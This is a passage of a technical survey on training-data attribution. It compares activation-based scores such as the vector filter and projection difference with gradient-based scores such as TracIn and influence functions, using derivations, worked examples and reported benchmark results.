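where h(x) is the document's average activation and μ is the average over all training documents. Centring makes no difference to the ranking in this case, because it subtracts the same number, ŵᵀμ, from every score. With the cosine it can change the order completely, as in the table above.

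### Vector filter and projection difference

Given a concept vector, the simplest score asks how far each training response points along it. Let a(x, y) be the average activation over the response y to prompt x. The vector filter is

$$\mathrm{VF}(x,y)=v^\top a(x,y)$$

A high score means that the model represents the training response as an expression of the trait, whether or not it would learn anything from that response. Kowal and colleagues point out that the vector filter can give high scores to responses similar to those the model already produces, and fine-tuning on such responses would change the model little.

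The projection difference, which they credit to Chen and colleagues, corrects for this. It has the model answer the training prompt itself, before fine-tuning, and subtracts the projection of that answer y′:

$$\mathrm{PD}(x,y)=v^\top\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Suppose v is a unit vector that represents evil. One training prompt asks for a villain's speech in a play. The training response has a projection of 5.0 onto v, but the model would have written a similar speech anyway, with a projection of 4.6. Another prompt asks about insulin. The training response gives dangerous advice and has a projection of 3.0, while the model's own answer would have had a projection of −1.0. The vector filter ranks the speech first, by 5.0 to 3.0, but the projection difference ranks the medical advice first, by 4.0 to 0.4, and the medical advice is more likely to change the model.

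The subtraction is a rough substitute for the model's error, and Kowal and colleagues derive both scores from an influence function by a series of approximations. The subtraction differs from the loss because it ignores every difference between the two answers that does not lie along v, and because it depends on which answer the model wrote. A second attempt at the same prompt could give a different score.

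The projection difference takes longer to compute than the vector filter because the model has to generate an answer to every training prompt. For 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 57 seconds for the vector filter, 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,161 seconds for an influence function, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian.

### Differences between responses and between models

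Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. A score for the accepted response alone ignores this comparison, so it could wrongly identify a pair as a source of rudeness when both responses are equally rude.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri therefore describe each pair by a difference of average activations:

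$$d(x)=a(x,y_{\text{acc}})-a(x,y_{\text{rej}})$$

They studied OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, provided the request came with a formatting instruction such as a 50-word limit. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 for which only the DPO model complied, and only when the formatting instruction was present. For each of these, they subtracted the activation for the earlier model's refusal from the activation for the DPO model's harmful answer. The behaviour vector b is the average of the 150 differences, and a pair's score is the cosine between b and d(x).

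All the activations come from the checkpoint just before DPO, even those for text that the later model wrote. The scores use layer 20, which was among the two most effective in a steering test of layers 16 to 26. The sign of the score has a clear meaning, because swapping the accepted and rejected responses turns d into −d and reverses the sign of the cosine. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused, while the lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse.

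Averaging 150 cases into one vector assumes that the cases share a single direction. Xiao and Aranguri also compared each pair with each of the 150 vectors and kept the highest cosine similarity. This can find examples that resemble one form of the behaviour but not the average.

The formula for d resembles the projection difference, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own. A pool of 20 language models wrote the responses in this dataset, so the rejected response does not show what the model under study would have said. The score therefore does not distinguish pairs that this model already ranks correctly from pairs it has yet to learn. Response length is again a problem. In a related analysis of ordinary prompts, Goodfire describes a harmless test prompt that matched a training pair because both involved longer responses.

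Rosser and Lee, who worked with the later model OLMo 3 7B, adapted the idea to ordinary fine-tuning, where there is no rejected response. They keep the text fixed and change the model. Let h₀(x) be the average activation of document x in the base model and h₁(x) the same after fine-tuning. The score is

$$s(x)=\hat v^\top\big[h_1(x)-h_0(x)\big],\qquad v=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[h_1(q_k)-h_0(q_k)\big]$$

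where the q's are K prompts that bring out the behaviour and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. A document scores highly if fine-tuning shifted its activations in the same direction as those of the prompts. Rosser and Lee call this a cosine similarity, but their formula scales only v, so documents with larger shifts can score higher for that reason alone.

This score contains information about the training run because it uses the trained model, but it is less clear whether that information concerns individual documents. The shift reflects how training on the whole dataset changed the model's encoding of a text, and a text that was never in the training data can shift just as far. If fine-tuning moves nearly all texts in the same direction, for instance towards the style of a chat assistant, that direction will dominate v. The score will then rank documents by how far they moved in that direction,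 regardless of the behaviour being studied.

### From closeness to responsibility

Researchers who use any of these scores for attribution assume that closeness in activation space indicates responsibility. Others retrieve examples by their activations without assuming this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that finds training data similar to its outputs, but explicitly does not claim that the data influenced them. This use requires only that the similarity reflect the model's actual representations, which it automatically does if the compared activations are the ones the model uses to make its prediction.

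Li and colleagues (2024) argue for working with activations. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless data and, separately, on harmful data. The parameters moved the same distance both times, 0.13, but the model complied with about 91% of harmful requests after the harmful data and with under 1% after the harmless data. They conclude that parameter changes need not reflect changes in behaviour. This is a good reason not to judge a training example by how far it moves the parameters. It is a weaker objection to gradient-based scores, which also account for the direction of the movement by comparing it with the query's gradient.

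The scores differ in how much of the training process they reflect. The table applies when similarity scores are computed on a single checkpoint.

| Score | Uses the training response | Uses the model's current error | Needs the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of prompts only | No | No | No |
| RepSim or mean pooling over the full text | Yes | No | No |
| Vector filter | Yes | No | No |
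| Projection difference | Yes | Roughly, through the model's own answer | No |
| Accepted minus rejected response | Yes, both responses | No | Only its answers, to define the behaviour |
| Shift from base to fine-tuned model | Yes | No | Yes |

The middle column matters most for the counterfactual question. An example that the model already fits has almost no effect, but its activations can still have a cosine similarity of 1 with the query's. RepT avoids this problem by including a gradient, which requires a backward pass for each example.

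Kowal and colleagues note that a developer can compute the vector filter and the projection difference before any fine-tuning, and so anticipate what a dataset will do to a model, which is impossible with scores that need the trained model. But a score computed before training does not depend on how the model is then trained. It is the same for one pass through the data as for ten, and the same even if the learning rate is too small to change the model. Like the dot product of gradients, it also gives an example the same score no matter how many near copies of it the dataset contains.

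## How the two scores are related mathematically

A gradient-based score includes an activation-based score as a factor. In one layer of a network, the dot product of two examples' gradients equals the dot product of their activations multiplied by the dot product of their error signals. An activation-based ranking leaves out the error signals, and this can reverse the order of the examples.

### Factorising the gradient of one layer

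Most of a transformer's parameters belong to linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input vector a, which holds the activations from the layer below, by a weight matrix W to produce the output s = Wa. The weight W_jk connects input k to output j. Raising it slightly raises s_j in proportion to a_k, and the loss then changes in proportion to d_j, the matching entry of the error signal. The gradient is therefore a matrix whose entries are the products d_j a_k:

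$$\nabla_W L=d\,a^\top$$

To take the dot product of the gradients of a training example z and a query q, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The sum splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{j,k}(d_{z,j}\,a_{z,k})(d_{q,j}\,a_{q,k})=(a_z\cdot a_q)\,(d_z\cdot d_q)$$

A training step of size η on z changes the layer's weights by −η d_z a_zᵀ, so it changes the layer's output on the query by exactly −η(a_z·a_q)d_z. The activation similarity a_z·a_q determines how large this change is, and the error-signal similarity d_z·d_q determines whether it lowers the query's loss.

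*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) divides the credit for a model's performance among its training examples as the model trains, and it uses the identity to save memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient has 16.8 million entries, while the activation and the error signal together have 8,192. A single backward pass yields both vectors for every example in a batch, so the method can compute all the dot products without building a gradient.

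### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose the last layer of a classifier turns an activation h into the probability p of the answer "yes" by the logistic formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), with weights w = (0, 6). The label y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The layer has one output, so its error signal is a single number, p − y. The query has h = (1, 0) and y = 1, so w·h is 0, p is 0.5 and the error signal is −0.5.

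| Training example | Label | p | Error signal | Activation similarity | Gradient dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.436) | 1 | 0.932 | −0.068 | 0.90 | +0.031 |
| B (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0.008 | −0.992 | 0.60 | +0.298 |
| C (0.98, 0.199) | 0 | 0.767 | +0.767 | 0.98 | −0.376 |

All the activations have length 1, to within rounding, so the dot product and the cosine give the same activation similarity. The activations rank the examples C, A, B, and the gradients rank them B, A, C.

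C is almost identical to the query but has the opposite label. A training step on C lowers the probability of "yes" for similar inputs, including the query. Because their activations match closely, this step harms the model's prediction on the query more than a step on a less similar example with the same error would.

A has the right label and a similar activation, but the model already gives it a probability of 93%, so there is little left to learn from it. B is the least similar of the three, but the model gives its correct label a probability of under 1%. Its error signal is about 15 times as large as A's, which more than makes up for the lower similarity. (B would have the same large error if its label were simply wrong. The score cannot distinguish a hard example from a mislabelled one.)

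Taking a single training step of size 0.1 on each example confirms the order. The query's probability rises from 0.500 to 0.515 after a step on B and to 0.502 after a step on A, and falls to 0.481 after a step on C.

### Summing over tokens and layers

In a language model, a layer processes every token of a text with the same weights. Each token t has its own activation a_t and error signal d_t, and the gradient for the text is the sum of the tokens' outer products. The dot product of two gradients then becomes a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text:

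$$\nabla_W L(z)\cdot\nabla_W L(q)=\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\,(a_{z,t}\cdot a_{q,u})\,(d_{z,t}\cdot d_{q,u})$$

An activation-based score that averages over tokens cannot reproduce this sum, because the average does not depend on which tokens had errors. Suppose the training text and the query both consist of two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average activations are identical, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the training text has an error only on its second token and the query only on its first, only that pair of tokens can contribute to the sum. Their activations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have a dot product of zero, so the gradient dot product is also zero.

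Two 1,000-token texts have a million token pairs. According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, processing the pairs takes less memory than building the gradients when 2T² is smaller than the number of weights, where T is the length of the text. In the layer with 16.8 million weights, this holds for texts up to 2,896 tokens. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) points out that the computation grows with the square of the text length and with the number of query examples.

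The full gradient dot product for a network is the sum of these expressions over all its layers. An activation-based score usually comes from one layer, so it also leaves out the activation similarities in the others.

The factorisation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so each product in the sum over j and k has its own scaling factor c_jk. The sum then factors into an activation part times an error part only if c_jk is the product of a term for j and a term for k.

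In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restore a fast computation by approximating Adam's update as linear in the current gradient. They also estimated the value of each training example by retraining on random subsets, once with plain gradient descent and once with Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058, though noise in the estimates would also lower this figure. The paper gives correlations of both 0.11 and 0.74 between the plain formula's scores and examples' actual contributions under Adam, so it is less clear how well the formula tracks those contributions.

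### How curvature rescales both factors

The influence function places the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. With K-FAC's two matrices in place of the Hessian, K_a (the average of aaᵀ) and K_d (the average of ddᵀ), the score for a pair of single vectors is still a product:

$$I(z,q)\approx\big(a_z^\top K_a^{-1}a_q\big)\,\big(d_z^\top K_d^{-1}d_q\big)$$

Each factor is still a similarity, but the inverse matrices shrink the directions in which the training examples are usually large. This has much the same effect as centring the activations. In an earlier example, which compared a query at (10, 1) with training activations at (9, 4), (13, −3) and (8, −1), the plain dot product ranked (13, −3) first, while centring ranked (9, 4) first. Rescaling with K_a estimated from the three training examples also ranks (9, 4) first, with a similarity of 1.54, compared with 0.84 for (13, −3) and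 0.65 for (8, −1). Part of the disagreement between a plain activation-based score and an influence function may therefore come from how they compare activations rather than from errors.

In practice the product form holds only approximately. Adding a damping constant to the curvature of the whole layer breaks it, and so does EK-FAC, which measures the curvature separately for every pairing of an activation direction with an error direction. The score is then a sum of many small products, each with its own weight:

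$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{(\alpha_{z,i}\,\alpha_{q,i})\,(\delta_{z,j}\,\delta_{q,j})}{\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda}$$

Here α and δ are the coordinates of the activation and the error signal along K-FAC's directions, Λ_ij is the measured curvature, and λ is the damping constant.

Curvature can change the sign of a score. In the logistic example, using the exact Hessian of the three training examples gives influence scores of +37.2 for B, −0.1 for A and −6.2 for C. The order is the same as before, but A's score is now slightly negative, even though A shares the query's label and has an activation similarity of 0.90. If A counted more in training, the model would fit it better almost entirely by raising the second weight. The first weight, the only one that affects the query, would fall slightly because of the other examples.

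### Representer points

A similar product appears when one asks which training examples make up a prediction, instead of which ones would change it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network trained with a penalty of λ‖W‖² on the weights of its last layer. If training has reached a point where the gradient with respect to W is zero, the pull of the penalty exactly balances the pull of the N training examples:

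$$2\lambda W+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i a_i^\top=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad W a_q=\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(-\frac{d_i}{2\lambda N}\Big)(a_i\cdot a_q)$$

The output W a_q, from which the network computes its class probabilities, is thus exactly the sum of one contribution from each training example. Each contribution, called a representer value, is the example's activation similarity to the query multiplied by a weight that depends on the example's error signal. A positive value for a class raises that class's score, and a negative value lowers it.

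Unlike gradient dot products, representer values do not contain the query's error signal, because they explain the model's output rather than its loss. With only two classes, that signal multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so leaving it out can reverse the ranking of the examples but not otherwise change it. The signal can still matter numerically. On a standard set of small photographs, Yeh and colleagues found that for over 30% of test images, the influence function gave every training image a score of exactly zero. They attribute such zeros to flat regions of the loss. In the factorisation, the query's error signal is close to zero when the model is confident and correct, which makes all the scores close to zero too.

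One example shows how the sign of the error adds information to a similarity search. A classifier of animal photographs misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that most strongly lowered the score for "antelope". These four showed antelopes with another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant, and were labelled as the other animal. A search by activations could also have found them, since they resemble the test images, but it would have listed them alongside correctly labelled antelopes.

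The decomposition is exact, but it does not predict the effect of removing an example, which would change the errors on all the others and, if the whole model were retrained, the activations as well. The theorem requires the penalty. For a model trained without it, Yeh and colleagues fit a new last layer to imitate the original model's outputs. The error signal then measures the gap between the new layer's outputs and the original model's, which matches the error on the training label only to the extent that the original model had fitted that label.

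### Loss times similarity

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, write the influence function, TracIn and the representer value in one common form:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\ell(z)\;S(z,q)\;\ell(q)$$

Here ℓ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, and S is a similarity between the two examples. For representer values, S is the similarity of the last layer's activations and ℓ(q) is 1. For TracIn, S is the dot product of the gradients of the two outputs, and for the influence function it also includes the inverse Hessian. The form follows from the chain rule, so it adds no approximation to those already in each score. If the model has several outputs, ℓ is a vector and S is a matrix.

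*Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) studies scores that multiply a training example's importance, which is the same for every query, by its similarity to the query. It proves that these are the only scores that satisfy a certain set of axioms. A purely activation-based score is the special case in which every training example has the same importance.

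Researchers often compute gradient-based scores from the last layer only, to save computation. Yeh, Taly and colleagues tested this choice on a small network that sorts news articles into four topics. They computed TracIn from one layer at a time, removed the highest-scoring training examples for each test article and retrained the network. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring examples. The table shows how the network's output for the correct topic changed, averaged over several numbers of removed examples. If a score is good, this output should fall a lot when the supporting (highest-scoring) examples are removed and rise a lot when the opposing (lowest-scoring) ones are removed.

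| Layer used for the score | Average cosine between two examples' gradients | Change after removing supporting examples | Change after removing opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | not reported | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The last layer did poorly, and removing the examples that its scores identified as opposing even lowered the output for the correct topic. Yeh, Taly and colleagues attribute this to a cancellation effect. In later layers, most examples share the same features, so almost every training example gets a large positive or negative score, and these scores largely cancel.

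The clearest case is the bias, a constant that a layer adds to each output. It acts like a weight whose input is always 1, so the activation similarity of any two examples is 1 and their bias gradients differ only through their errors. The network had only 102 bias parameters, yet their gradients, added up over training, were larger than those of the weights. Leaving the biases out of TracIn strengthened the effect of removing supporting examples from −0.036 to −0.065 and the effect of removing opposing examples from +0.011 to +0.046.

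The first layer succeeds even though its input encodes only the word itself. The activation similarity of two tokens is therefore 1 if they are the same word and 0 otherwise, so a ranking by these activations would only count shared words. The error signal adds information about context, which it picks up as it passes back through the whole network to this layer.

Yeh, Taly and colleagues show this with sentence pairs containing the word "not", taken from a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The gradients for "not" had a dot product of 0.34 for two pairs that used it to express dislike and had the same label. The dot product was −0.12 when the labels were opposite, and −0.05 when the word was part of the phrase "not only". The activation similarity is the same in all three comparisons, so the differences come entirely from the error signals.

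The advantage persisted in a larger network, a BERT language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments. Removing up to 100 of the 50,000 training comments lowered the output for the correct class by an average of 0.100 when the comments were chosen using the word embeddings, and by 0.013 when they were chosen using the last layer. The paper limits its conclusion about the last layer to classifiers trained as a whole. The conclusion may not hold for models that generate text, or when only the last layer is fine-tuned.

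*For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores training data with the last layer's gradient alone, an approach that did well in a test on language models. At that layer, the error signal is the model's predicted probabilities for the next token minus the correct answer, so no backward pass is necessary. The error-signal similarity of two tokens is large when both texts continue with the same word and the model gave that word a low probability in both. If the probability was 0.1 in both texts, the similarity is at least 0.81, whereas at 0.99 it is close to zero. If the next words differ, the similarity is large only if the model wrongly gave a high probability to the same third word in both texts.

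Deng and colleagues also set the error-signal similarity to 1 for every pair of tokens, which reduces the score to a similarity of activations. In one test, the training data contained several kinds of sentence transformation, and a good score should rank examples of the query's own kind first. With the error signals included, 98.9% of the top-ranked examples for Qwen2.5-1.5B were of the right kind, compared with 14.8% without them. For the larger Llama 2 13B, the figures were 100% and 56.3%. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of the error factor, since nothing else in the formula changed. But the test didn't measure whether removing the top-ranked examples from the training data would change the model.

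### From Concept Influence to the vector filter

Some activation-based scores compare training examples with a concept vector instead of a query. Kowal and colleagues connect these to influence functions through a series of steps that starts from a score they call Concept Influence. For a concept vector v at layer ℓ, let f_v(q) = v·a_ℓ(q) be the concept activation on a test input q, meaning how strongly the model's activation points along v. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this number in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

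$$I_v(z,q)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(q)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

With the minus sign, a positive score means that giving z more weight raises the concept activation. The influence function needs no minus sign in the convention used so far, because a positive score means that the query's loss falls. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, but a second omission later in their derivation cancels the first.

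Replacing the loss gives a score that measures something different, not an approximation of the original score. The new score no longer depends on the exact wording of a target answer, but it still depends on the test input. It also doesn't depend on the parameters above layer ℓ, at least when the Hessian has no cross-layer terms, because those parameters cannot affect an activation below them.

The next step replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as TracIn does. This is an approximation, and it discards the discount for training examples that duplicate one another. The chain rule then gives an exact expression for what is left:

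$$-\nabla_\theta f_v(q)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z)=-v^\top M\,g_z,\qquad M=J_qJ_z^\top$$

Here g_z is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation at layer ℓ. J_q and J_z are matrices that describe how the activations of q and z respond to small changes in the parameters. Their product M, the kernel, describes how far a parameter change that moves the activation of z also moves that of q. (The formula treats each text as having one activation vector. In a transformer the loss depends on the vectors of all the tokens, so averaging them is a further simplification.)

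Kowal and colleagues then set M to the identity to avoid computing J_q and J_z. For a single linear layer, where the activation is Wx for an input x, M equals (x_q·x_z) times the identity, and x_q·x_z is the activation similarity from the factorisation. Setting M to the identity therefore removes the similarity between the training example and the test input, so the score measures only the agreement between the error signal and v and no longer depends on the test input.

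The following step replaces the gradient with a difference of activations:

$$-g_z\ \propto\ a(x,y)-a(x,y')$$

where y is the training response to prompt x and y′ is the model's own response. The minus sign belongs here because training moves activations against the gradient. Kowal and colleagues omit it, which is the second omission. The result is the projection difference, with the correct sign.

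This step is a heuristic. At the output layer, the negative gradient is a target minus a prediction, like the y − p of the logistic example. At a middle layer, however, g_z describes how the activations for one fixed text should change to make that text more probable, whereas the projection difference compares the activations for two different texts. The substitution also discards how probable the training response was, so two responses with the same activation difference get the same score even if the model assigned one a high probability and the other a probability near zero.

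Dropping the model's own response from the score leaves the vector filter, vᵀa(x, y), and discards the remaining information about what the model would have done without training.

| Step | Status | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the query's loss with the concept activation | A different question | The target answer and the layers above v |
| Replace the Hessian with the identity | Approximation | Curvature and redundancy among examples |
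| Apply the chain rule | Exact | None |
| Replace the kernel M with the identity | Heuristic | Similarity between the training example and the test input |
| Replace the gradient with an activation difference | Heuristic | How probable the training response was |
| Drop the model's own response | Heuristic | What the model already does |

The logistic example can go through the same steps if the concept is the output w·h, so that v is 1.

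| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence without the Hessian | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| Without the kernel (equal to y − p) | 0.07 | 0.99 | −0.77 |
| Without the model's own answer (y alone) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the kernel doesn't change the order, because the three activation similarities are close. Replacing the gradient with a difference has no effect here, because y − p is already a difference. Dropping p, the model's own answer, makes A and B equal, even though the model has already learned A and gets B badly wrong.

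Kowal and colleagues describe the projection-based scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence, but their derivation doesn't bound the error of its last three steps. The derivation supports trying the scores more strongly than it supports treating them as estimates of a counterfactual effect.

The derivation also shows that two activation-based scores can have little in common. RepSim compares the activations of a training example with those of the query, so it corresponds to the activation factor of the gradient dot product and leaves out the errors. The projection difference is a substitute for the error factor and does not measure similarity to the query. There is therefore no mathematical reason to expect these two scores to agree more with each other than either does with an influence function.

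### When the two rankings must coincide

For one linear layer with one activation per example, the gradient dot product and the activation dot product give the same ranking if the error-signal similarity d_z·d_q is the same positive number for every training example. Otherwise, the rankings may still agree by chance. When two examples have positive activation and error-signal similarities, the gradient dot product reverses their activation ranking whenever the example with the lower activation similarity has the higher error-signal similarity, and by a larger factor. In the logistic example, A's activation similarity to the query is 1.5 times B's, but B's error signal is about 15 times as large as A's.

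A language model's activations often all have similar cosines with the query's, so a very small difference in error-signal similarity can reverse the order of two examples under the gradient-based score. If their activation cosines are 0.975 and 0.947, the second example ranks higher when its error-signal similarity is 3% greater.

The condition holds for some examples at the start of training. If an untrained classifier gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K, the error-signal similarity is 1 − 1/K for every example with the query's label and −1/K for every other example. Within the query's class, the last layer's gradient therefore ranks examples in the same order as the activations do. Examples from other classes rank below them if all activation similarities are positive. The agreement disappears during training because the model fits some examples sooner than others.

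Normalising the gradients extends the agreement between the two scores. In a single layer, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the activations multiplied by the cosine of the error signals. With only one output, the cosine of the error signals can only be 1 or −1, so gradient cosine and activation cosine rank examples with the query's label identically throughout training. In the logistic example, the gradient cosines are 0.90 for A, 0.60 for B and −0.98 for C, so A again ranks above B. Switching from the dot product to the cosine to keep outliers from dominating therefore also moves the score closer to an activation-based one.

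The condition is much stricter for texts. If every pair of tokens had the same error-signal similarity and the loss were an average over tokens, the double sum would reduce to the dot product of the two mean activations, which is the mean-pooled score. But tokens with different correct continuations have different error signals, so real texts do not meet this condition. With several layers, the activation similarities in the other layers would also have to give the same ranking. With curvature, the activation-based score would have to use the same rescaling matrix K_a.

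The projection difference gives the same ranking as Concept Influence without the Hessian if, for every training example, the kernel M is the same positive multiple of the identity and the activation difference is the same positive multiple of −g_z. The vector filter gives the same ranking as the projection difference if the model's own responses all have the same projection onto v. When v represents evil, this may nearly hold for a dataset of ordinary questions that the model would answer harmlessly. It fails if some prompts, such as a request for a villain's speech, already lead the model to write responses with a larger projection onto v.

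## What the top-ranked examples share with the query

Researchers have checked whether the top-ranked examples share the query's answer format, the fact it states or its class label. These checks test parts of a common summary of attribution research, which is that gradient-based scores retrieve examples with the same form as the query, while activation-based scores retrieve examples with the same meaning. Several of the checks include no activation-based score, so on their own they cannot show that the two families differ.

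### Answer format

Format and topic usually go together in training data. Tests of factual knowledge, for example, tend to be multiple choice, so a score that matched only the format would appear to match the knowledge as well. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two. They took questions from five benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code. They then rewrote each benchmark's questions in seven answer formats, which fall into three classes:

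- a judgement, answered with True/False or Yes/No
- a choice among four options, labelled A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4
- an answer written out in JSON, a notation for structured data

This produced 35 datasets, so they could compare datasets that shared a task but not a format, or a format but not a task. For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They then averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples from two datasets. Noisy gradients lower this average, so they divided it by a measure of how well the gradients within each dataset agree:

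$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}}$$

Here ĉ(A, B) is the average cosine between gradients from the two datasets, and c_A and c_B are the averages within each. If c_A and c_B were both 0.25 and ĉ(A, B) were 0.10, the corrected value would be 0.4. A corrected value of 0.4 therefore does not mean that individual gradients have a cosine of 0.4.

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with the same answer format but different tasks, and about zero between datasets with the same task but formats from different classes, no higher than between datasets that shared neither task nor format class. The ordering was the same for models from four families with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from early in pretraining until after instruction tuning. Shared vocabulary does not fully explain this, because Kim and colleagues left out the parameters that convert words to and from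 activations, and alignment was high within a class even between formats with different symbols, such as A–D and 1–4.

A likely reason is that the loss covers only the answer. A multiple-choice question about pulsars and one about fractions require different knowledge, but in both the model has to pick an option and write its label. The correct label varies between questions, so the examples share the procedure. The format is therefore part of the task. Judging a statement, choosing an option and writing out an answer are different tasks, and practice at one may not help with another.

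The study compares averages over datasets, whereas attribution ranks individual examples. Comparing 64 examples with 64 others gives 4,096 pairs, of which at most 64, or 1.6%, consist of the same question in two formats. The result shows that a task has no common gradient direction across format classes, but a gradient may still contain information about the particular question. Hinterleitner and colleagues could almost always use the full gradient to identify the original of a paraphrased training example.

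Kim and colleagues also analysed training data that LESS, the gradient-based selection method, had chosen for three target benchmarks. For each target, LESS chose the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, none of which came from the target benchmarks. Kim and colleagues sorted the examples by answer format using a set of rules, which matched manual labels on 27 of 30 examples.

| Target benchmark | Answer format of the target | Share of the pool with this format | Share of the selection relative to the pool |
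|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
| BBH | Reasoning followed by an answer | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

Each selection contained a larger share of examples in the target's own format than the pool did. Option letters were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the pool, but the pool had so few that they still made up only about 3% of the selection. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to about 14% of that selection. The data's source may also explain part of the pattern, since about 80% of the short answers in the pool came from one of its four source datasets.

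Xia and colleagues said that the LESS signal "goes beyond surface form cues" and identifies examples of the necessary reasoning skills. Kim and colleagues' analysis counts against this interpretation, but they do not dispute the gains LESS achieved, and they point out that format-matched data often does improve benchmark scores. If a model must answer with a letter, training on examples with letter answers may lower its loss, and a gradient-based score that selects such examples may be predicting their effect correctly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the selected examples teach the subject of the query.

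*FASTTRACK* (2024), an earlier paper on tracing facts to training data, left TracIn out of the comparison on one dataset because gradient similarity is only meaningful when the query and the training data use the same question-and-answer format.

### Stating a fact and raising its probability

Suppose a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA", and its training data includes a college directory that says Carleton is in the United States. If the model already predicts every word of that entry, more training on it would change very little. A page about other American colleges could still raise the probability of "USA", without saying where Carleton is, by teaching the model that colleges with similar names tend to be American. A search for the source of the fact should return the directory, but a correct estimate of counterfactual effect might rank the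 other page higher.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested how well attribution scores find texts that state a given fact. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with one entity in each sentence masked for the model to fill in. Their queries were facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each query, they used the scores to rank the sentences that express the fact together with up to 300 others. Some of these others shared words with the query, some shared its answer, and some were chosen at random.

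One study compared three scores: a version of TracIn with normalised gradients, the cosine between average activations, and BM25. BM25 is a standard search formula that counts the words two texts share, giving rare words more weight, and does not use the model. The study measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a correct sentence always comes first and 50 if the highest-ranked correct sentence always comes second.

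| Score | Wikipedia facts, fine-tuned model | Wikipedia facts, model before fine-tuning | Invented facts, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Activation similarity | 64.3 | 60.6 | 99.6 |
| Sum of TracIn and activation similarity | 58.5 | 67.7 | 100.0 |

Counting shared words worked better on the Wikipedia facts than either gradient-based or activation-based measures. Activation similarity did better than TracIn with the fine-tuned model, but TracIn did slightly better with checkpoints from before fine-tuning. One explanation is saturation, meaning that gradients contain little information about facts the model has already learned. Activation-based scores do not have this problem. Before fine-tuning, the sum of the two scores did better than either alone, which suggests that they partly succeed on different queries.

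The invented facts concerned numbered entities with several names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The query and the correct sentence therefore often used different words, which made the search method BM25 less useful. Because the facts were invented, the model could have learned them only in fine-tuning. Gradient-based and activation-based measures were both almost perfect here.

Both families of measures gave their best results on Wikipedia facts at the embedding layer, where the network looks up a vector for each word before processing the context. Akyürek and colleagues infer that much of the success of activation similarity came from matching vocabulary. The best activation-based score in this test therefore largely measured shared words. The gradient at the same layer also reflects context, through the error signal.

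*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to the entire 160-billion-token pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters. Its score, TrackStar, is the cosine between gradients corrected using the optimiser's running averages and an approximation of the Hessian.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" first estimated the Hessian from the training data alone, as is usual, and found that many of the top results mainly imitated the queries' template. To correct this, the paper estimated the Hessian partly from the queries themselves, so that directions common to all the queries counted for less. It adjusted the mixture to suppress about 1,000 of roughly 65,000 gradient dimensions. The influence of format on a gradient-based score therefore depends on how the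 Hessian is estimated. However, a Hessian that depends on the queries no longer describes the training loss, so the score is further from an estimate of what removing an example would do.

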